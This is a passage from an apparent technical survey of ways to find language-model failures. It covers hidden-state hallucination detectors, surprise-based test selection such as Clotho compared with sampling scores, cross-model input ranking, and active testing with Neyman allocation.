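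Vazhentsev and colleagues also looked for false claims within long answers by Mistral-7B. A false claim scored higher than a true one 65% of the time with learned distances, 62% with the claim's probability, and 49% with SAPLMA. A probability score that checks whether the model's alternative words would have changed the meaning reached 72% alone and 75% when combined with the distances.

Long answers contain many tokens unrelated to the error. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) pools hidden states more selectively for cybersecurity questions. It takes them from about 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and averages them only over the tokens that spell out the code of an attack technique or software weakness. For multiple-choice questions, it uses only the token with the answer's letter. This is practical only when a program can locate the important part of the answer.

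When a model answers from supplied documents, the prompt can replace the reference set. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures the distance between the distribution of hidden states in the response and that in the prompt, which contains the documents. It reports state-of-the-art or competitive results. The standard version uses a small labelled set to choose which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) to measure. Another version needs no labelled errors because it chooses the heads using a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

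### Surprise before the model answers

Fewer studies directly test surprise as a way to choose inputs for language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), for example, mentions surprise but focuses on measures based on which neurons a test activates. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the original method. Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo, two of the three researchers who introduced surprise scores, co-wrote it.

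The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks, each with 6,000 to 20,518 inputs. The tasks included adding up the odd numbers in a list, correcting spelling, repairing broken data files, finding bugs in code and sorting news by topic. An input counted as a pass if the model answered correctly in more than five of ten runs.

Clotho takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, two-thirds of the way through the layers. It reduces this trace with principal component analysis, initially to ten dimensions, and fits a Gaussian mixture to inputs that the model passed. The surprise score is therefore MLSA with these inputs as the reference set instead of the training data. It can be computed before the model generates any output.

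The reference set starts with about ten hand-written inputs that the model usually gets right. Clotho then chooses ten more at a time for people to label, up to a total of 500. Half could belong to several of the mixture's clusters, and half are the furthest from anything already chosen. Choosing inputs this way raised the correlation with the true pass rate by 16% compared with choosing at random, but by only 2.5% compared with choosing distant inputs alone.

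With 500 labels, Clotho gave a failing input a higher score than a passing one 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for MDSA. On average across the 24 combinations of task and model, Clotho's top 100 inputs contained about 80 failures, MDSA's about 72 and a random 100 about 39.

The gap between Clotho and MDSA depended on how the traces clustered. On the task of adding odd numbers, Llama's traces formed scattered clusters. MDSA's top 100 contained 29 failures, fewer than the 38 expected at random, while Clotho's contained 96. On spelling, the traces formed one large cluster, and MDSA separated passes from failures slightly better than Clotho (for Llama, 77.6% against 74.8%). Even Clotho was weak on news topics, at 58% to 64%.

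The reference set has to come from the task being tested. When Yoon and colleagues plotted spelling inputs along the main directions of variation for news topics, passes and failures overlapped much more. Moving from a layer at two-thirds of the model's depth to one at half lowered the correlation with the pass rate by 12.5% on average, and moving to one at one-third lowered it by 38.8%.

### Clotho against probability and sampling

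The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the model's pass rate, averaged over the eight tasks, with the sign set so that higher is better.

| Score | What it needs | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | 500 labelled inputs | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MDSA | 500 random inputs | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Probability of the prompt | Nothing more | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
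| Average token probability | One answer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average token entropy | One answer | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Variation in hidden states | Ten answers | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Clotho did better than both token-based scores on all three models. It beat semantic entropy on Gemma and roughly matched it on the other two. The variation in hidden states across ten sampled answers did clearly better than Clotho on Llama and Mistral. Neither this score nor semantic entropy uses labels, so sampling ten answers may be the better choice when computing power is plentiful and people's time is scarce.

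Clotho was much faster. Collecting the hidden states took minutes and fitting the mixture took 4.4 seconds on average, while generating all the answers took several days. Clotho also did best on bug-finding, where the sampling scores were close to useless. On Gemma, its correlation there was 0.70, compared with 0.09 for semantic entropy. Agreement among ten answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

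The scores also flagged different failures. For four of the tasks, Yoon and colleagues took the inputs that Llama failed at least eight times out of ten and counted an input as flagged if it was in the top quarter by Clotho, token entropy or variation in hidden states. Only 5.7% to 15% of these inputs were flagged by all three scores, but more than half were flagged by at least one. Using several scores together should therefore reveal failures that any single score would miss.

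The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the same 500 labels. Clotho fits its mixture only to the passes and uses the failures just to help choose the number of dimensions. A classifier could learn directly from both and might do better, especially on tasks where the model fails often, so we can't tell whether a surprise score is the best use of those labels. We also can't tell from the description of MDSA whether its reference set excluded failures, and therefore whether its results required labels.

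### Counting all the labels

The 500 reference labels that Clotho requires are 5.4% of the inputs on average. Yoon and colleagues don't report how many labels a tester would need in total with and without Clotho, but their failure counts allow a rough estimate of the saving.

On average, 38.7% of the inputs failed, and Clotho's top 500 contained 354 failures. Suppose a tester labels 500 inputs for the reference set and then the top 500. If the reference inputs fail at the average rate, the total is

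$$0.387\times 500+354\approx 548\ \text{failures from 1,000 labels}$$

Random labelling would need about 1,415 labels (548/0.387) to find as many, so the saving is about 29%. If the tester stops after the top 100, the saving falls to about 15%, because the reference set accounts for most of the labels.

If the model hasn't changed, the tester can reuse the reference set to rank new inputs for the same task, without labeling another 500 reference inputs. Finding 354 failures then takes 500 new labels instead of about 915, or 45% fewer. A model update may change the hidden states, so the tester would need to run the reference inputs again and check whether they still pass.

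A reference set with 100 labels may be nearly as useful as one with 500. Averaged over all tasks and models, Clotho's correlation with the pass rate was 0.33 with 100 labels and 0.37 with 500. However, Yoon and colleagues give failure counts only for 500 labels.

The saving could differ in practice for two reasons. The models in this experiment failed often, so random labelling already found many errors. All eight tasks also have clear correct answers, so one label is enough to check all ten runs of an input. For open-ended writing, a person might have to judge each of the ten answers separately.

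### Ranking inputs for hosted models

The hidden states of hosted models are usually unavailable, so Yoon and colleagues used the open models to rank inputs for them. They checked the ranking on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with 2,000 queries per task for each model.

The top 100 contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 for a random 100. For sets of 500, the figures were about 156 and 95. Some inputs are apparently difficult for many models, so a tester can find them without access to the model being tested.

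The results varied widely between tasks. On spelling, Gemma's ranking put 187 of Claude Haiku's failures in the top 500, compared with 59 for random selection. On repairing data files, Mistral's ranking found only 8 of GPT-4o mini's failures, compared with 15 for random selection. An open model can't reveal a weakness that only the hosted model has, and its own weaknesses may push the wrong inputs to the top. The hosted models were small and inexpensive, and the overlap with the failures of today's strongest models may be smaller.

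If difficulty lies largely in the input, hidden states may not be necessary. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) uses only the text of test inputs to choose those that differ most from the ones already chosen. One of its distances measures how much better two texts compress together than separately. Selecting tests by this distance found relatively many failures on a collection of reasoning tasks, including one whose inputs are strings of brackets. Distances based on word pairs or sentence meaning did not significantly improve on random selection. Yoon and colleagues compared Clotho with the probability of the prompt, but not with distances between texts.

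*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method for finding failures that occur only occasionally. An automatic judge labels five answers to every prompt. The method then uses each prompt's wording, meaning and similarity to other prompts to predict whether it is worth running many more times. One of the authors checked 200 of the judge's labels. The method saves repeated runs, but every prompt needs some judged answers at the start.

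### Estimating accuracy from a subset

Many testers of language models want to know the overall score on a benchmark, which they can't get from sorting questions by surprise. In active testing, they choose which questions to label so that their estimate of the score is as accurate as possible, and correct for the uneven selection.

One approach divides the questions into groups and labels more of those where the results are harder to predict. If group *h* contains a share $W_h$ of the questions and its results have a standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the best division of *n* labels is

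$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k W_k\sigma_k}$$

This rule is called Neyman allocation. Suppose 80% of the questions are familiar and the model fails 5% of them, while the other 20% are unfamiliar and it fails half. For pass-or-fail results, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* is the failure rate, so it is 0.22 for the familiar group and 0.50 for the unfamiliar one. With 100 labels, the tester would label about 64 familiar questions and 36 unfamiliar ones.

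The tester then weights each group's failure rate by its size, which gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate of 14%. Its standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 100 randomly chosen questions. A random sample would need about 160 questions to be as accurate, so the method saves more than a third of the labels. In practice the saving is smaller, because the tester has to estimate the two standard deviations first.

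Surprise scores could supply the groups, as they did for the code classifiers that Asgari and colleagues tested. *AcTracer* (2024) similarly clusters test questions by the model's hidden states, then uses the results so far to decide which cluster to sample from next. It also uses the model's outputs, because methods based only on hidden states or only on outputs did not give reliably accurate estimates in preliminary tests. The paper reports an improvement of up to 38.83% over earlier methods, but this figure doesn't measure labels saved.

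*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the rule to models that generate free text or answer questions about images. The method requires no training. On several benchmarks with Qwen and GPT models, it was more accurate than uniform random sampling and nearly as accurate as allocation with the standard deviations known in advance.

Choosing the questions also takes computing time, which can be considerable with a large model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced this time by using a smaller model to guide the choice. They gave it a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of training it, and did not update it as more labels came in. Their estimates were much more accurate than those from randomly chosen questions, and they could choose good questions without running the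 tested model on the whole pool. They also provide a way to estimate the method's error during testing, which can help a tester decide when to stop labelling.
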